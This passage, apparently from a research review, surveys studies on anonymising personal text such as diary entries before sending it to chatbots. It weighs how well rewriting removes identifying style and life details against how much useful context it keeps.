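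*similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

The result is close to 1 when two texts have very similar meanings. The original replies were about as similar to the replies to the rewrites as they were to the replies ChatGPT gave to the original queries without the earlier conversation.

A high score suggests that two replies have similar content, but it doesn't show that either is correct or suits the person who asked. Two replies about quitting cannabis could score as nearly identical even if only one took account of the user's panic attacks. Two of the researchers also compared replies themselves and judged that 87% of the trained version's rewrites and 91% of the second version's preserved usefulness. The queries came from real people's donated chats, but those people did not judge the replies or try the tool.

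### What is left without the names

Replacing a name in a diary changes only a few places and leaves the writer's style intact throughout. The person who wrote about Dana, for example, leaves out "I" at the start of a sentence and ends with a blunt question, and both habits remain when "Dana" becomes "[Name 1]".

*Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026) examined 250 collections of tweets, each from a different person, for revealing signals. Informal style, such as slang and abbreviations, appeared in 98.8% of the collections, and details of personal life appeared in 81.6%. The researchers then had Claude rewrite each collection in formal prose without identifying details, while a second model checked for anything it had missed. The rewriting eliminated the informal style, but 48.4% of the collections still contained details of personal life. The researchers explain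 that people often reveal their circumstances indirectly, and that removing every clue would damage the meaning.

The researchers also tested how well Claude could imitate each person. When it worked from the original tweets, two AI judges found its imitation more typical of the person than the human-written version about half the time. With the rewritten tweets, this fell to 13%. Rewriting clearly removed much of each person's voice, but the study did not test whether anyone could identify the writers, and removing slang that nearly everyone uses would not make them harder to identify.

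In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) found that a tool that removes names and evens out style barely reduced their success at linking anonymous chats to the people who wrote them. Their matching method used meaning as well as wording, and this kind of editing doesn't change the subjects people write about.

Life circumstances can also identify someone to a reader who knows them. For *Anonpsy* (2026), five psychiatrists judged rewritten case histories. In one case, a model had removed the explicit identifiers but kept the doses, a side effect and the order in which treatments failed. All five found this version easier to recognise than the one by Anonpsy, the researchers' tool, which changed more of the story. In another case, both versions reminded them of the original patient. Mark might recognise his own marriage in the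 diary entry just as easily.

### When people do the rewriting

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) asked 240 Americans to rewrite short comments so that a language model could no longer infer a particular fact about the writer, such as an occupation. They succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time, but a diarist who used it would be sending OpenAI the text they want to hide, so they would need a model that runs on their own device. Rescriber, a tool for removing stated personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it replaced them with more general wording.

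Most people rephrased the text, which was the least successful approach because it tended to leave the clue in place. Deleting the clue or making it vaguer worked better. One participant changed "MBA" to "my degree", and the model could no longer infer the qualification. But the replacement can still be too specific. Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married.

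The comments were synthetic, so the participants were not protecting their own secrets, and they knew which fact to hide. A diarist has to spot the clues first, and when participants tried to predict what a model could infer, they did only a little better than chance.

Warnings help, but people may rely on them too much. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes ten people using a chatbot with and without a panel that flagged sensitive details. Without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy. With it, everyone became aware of the details it flagged, but only one person looked for other sensitive details. Four others noticed or suspected that the panel had missed something, such as a bank account number, but did nothing.

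### When the personal detail is the point

Someone who writes about a panic attack usually wants to discuss it, so a tool that hides it defeats the purpose. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to tools that treat all personal details alike. The paper's own tool, IntentAnony, first works out what the writer is trying to do, then keeps the details that serve that aim and weakens other personal clues.

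IntentAnony, a tool that rewrites text to hide personal details, reduced a model's accuracy at guessing personal facts from 65% to 35% on one set of Reddit-style posts, and it kept the text closer to the original than rival tools did. On another set, it reduced accuracy from 61% to 41%, while a rival that changed the text more reduced it to 33%. People also assessed the results, but the usefulness score measures the rewritten text and not a chatbot's answers to it, so those answers could still be worse.

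A tool can also misjudge which details matter. *Need to Know* (2026) gives its rewriting model the example of someone with diabetes who takes metformin and whose sister has suggested a keto diet. The recommended rewrite is a request for advice on "managing diabetes and considering dietary changes". Leaving out the sister does no harm, but the rewrite also omits the name of the drug and the type of diet, which a doctor would want to know.

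The objection is weaker when the diarist mainly wants sympathy. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), an interview study, suggests that validating someone's feelings may require less personal context than giving tailored advice. The generalised entry would probably be enough to get a kind reply, but the abstract question would not, because it doesn't describe anyone to sympathise with.

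Some evidence also suggests that removing details often does little damage. *Redakto* (2026), which presents an anonymising tool, reports that redacted texts were about as useful as the originals for the tasks it tested. *SENSE-7* (2025) anonymised 695 chatbot conversations on subjects from mental health to work emails, and had to drop only 23 because removing enough detail would have spoiled the context. But those conversations had already taken place, and keeping a finished conversation understandable is easier than getting good advice without the details.

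*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) includes a rule that a person could apply by hand. It keeps a private detail only if a correct or useful answer needs that exact detail, and otherwise removes it or substitutes something generic. For the diary entry, that might give:

> A friend told me a secret that upset me. I had a panic attack on the tram home, the second this month. Why do other people's problems do this to me?

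This gives the provider the diarist's health information but nothing about Dana's marriage. The full story can stay in a notebook. The rule would help less if the diarist later wanted advice about whether to tell Mark, because the question would then be about the secret itself.
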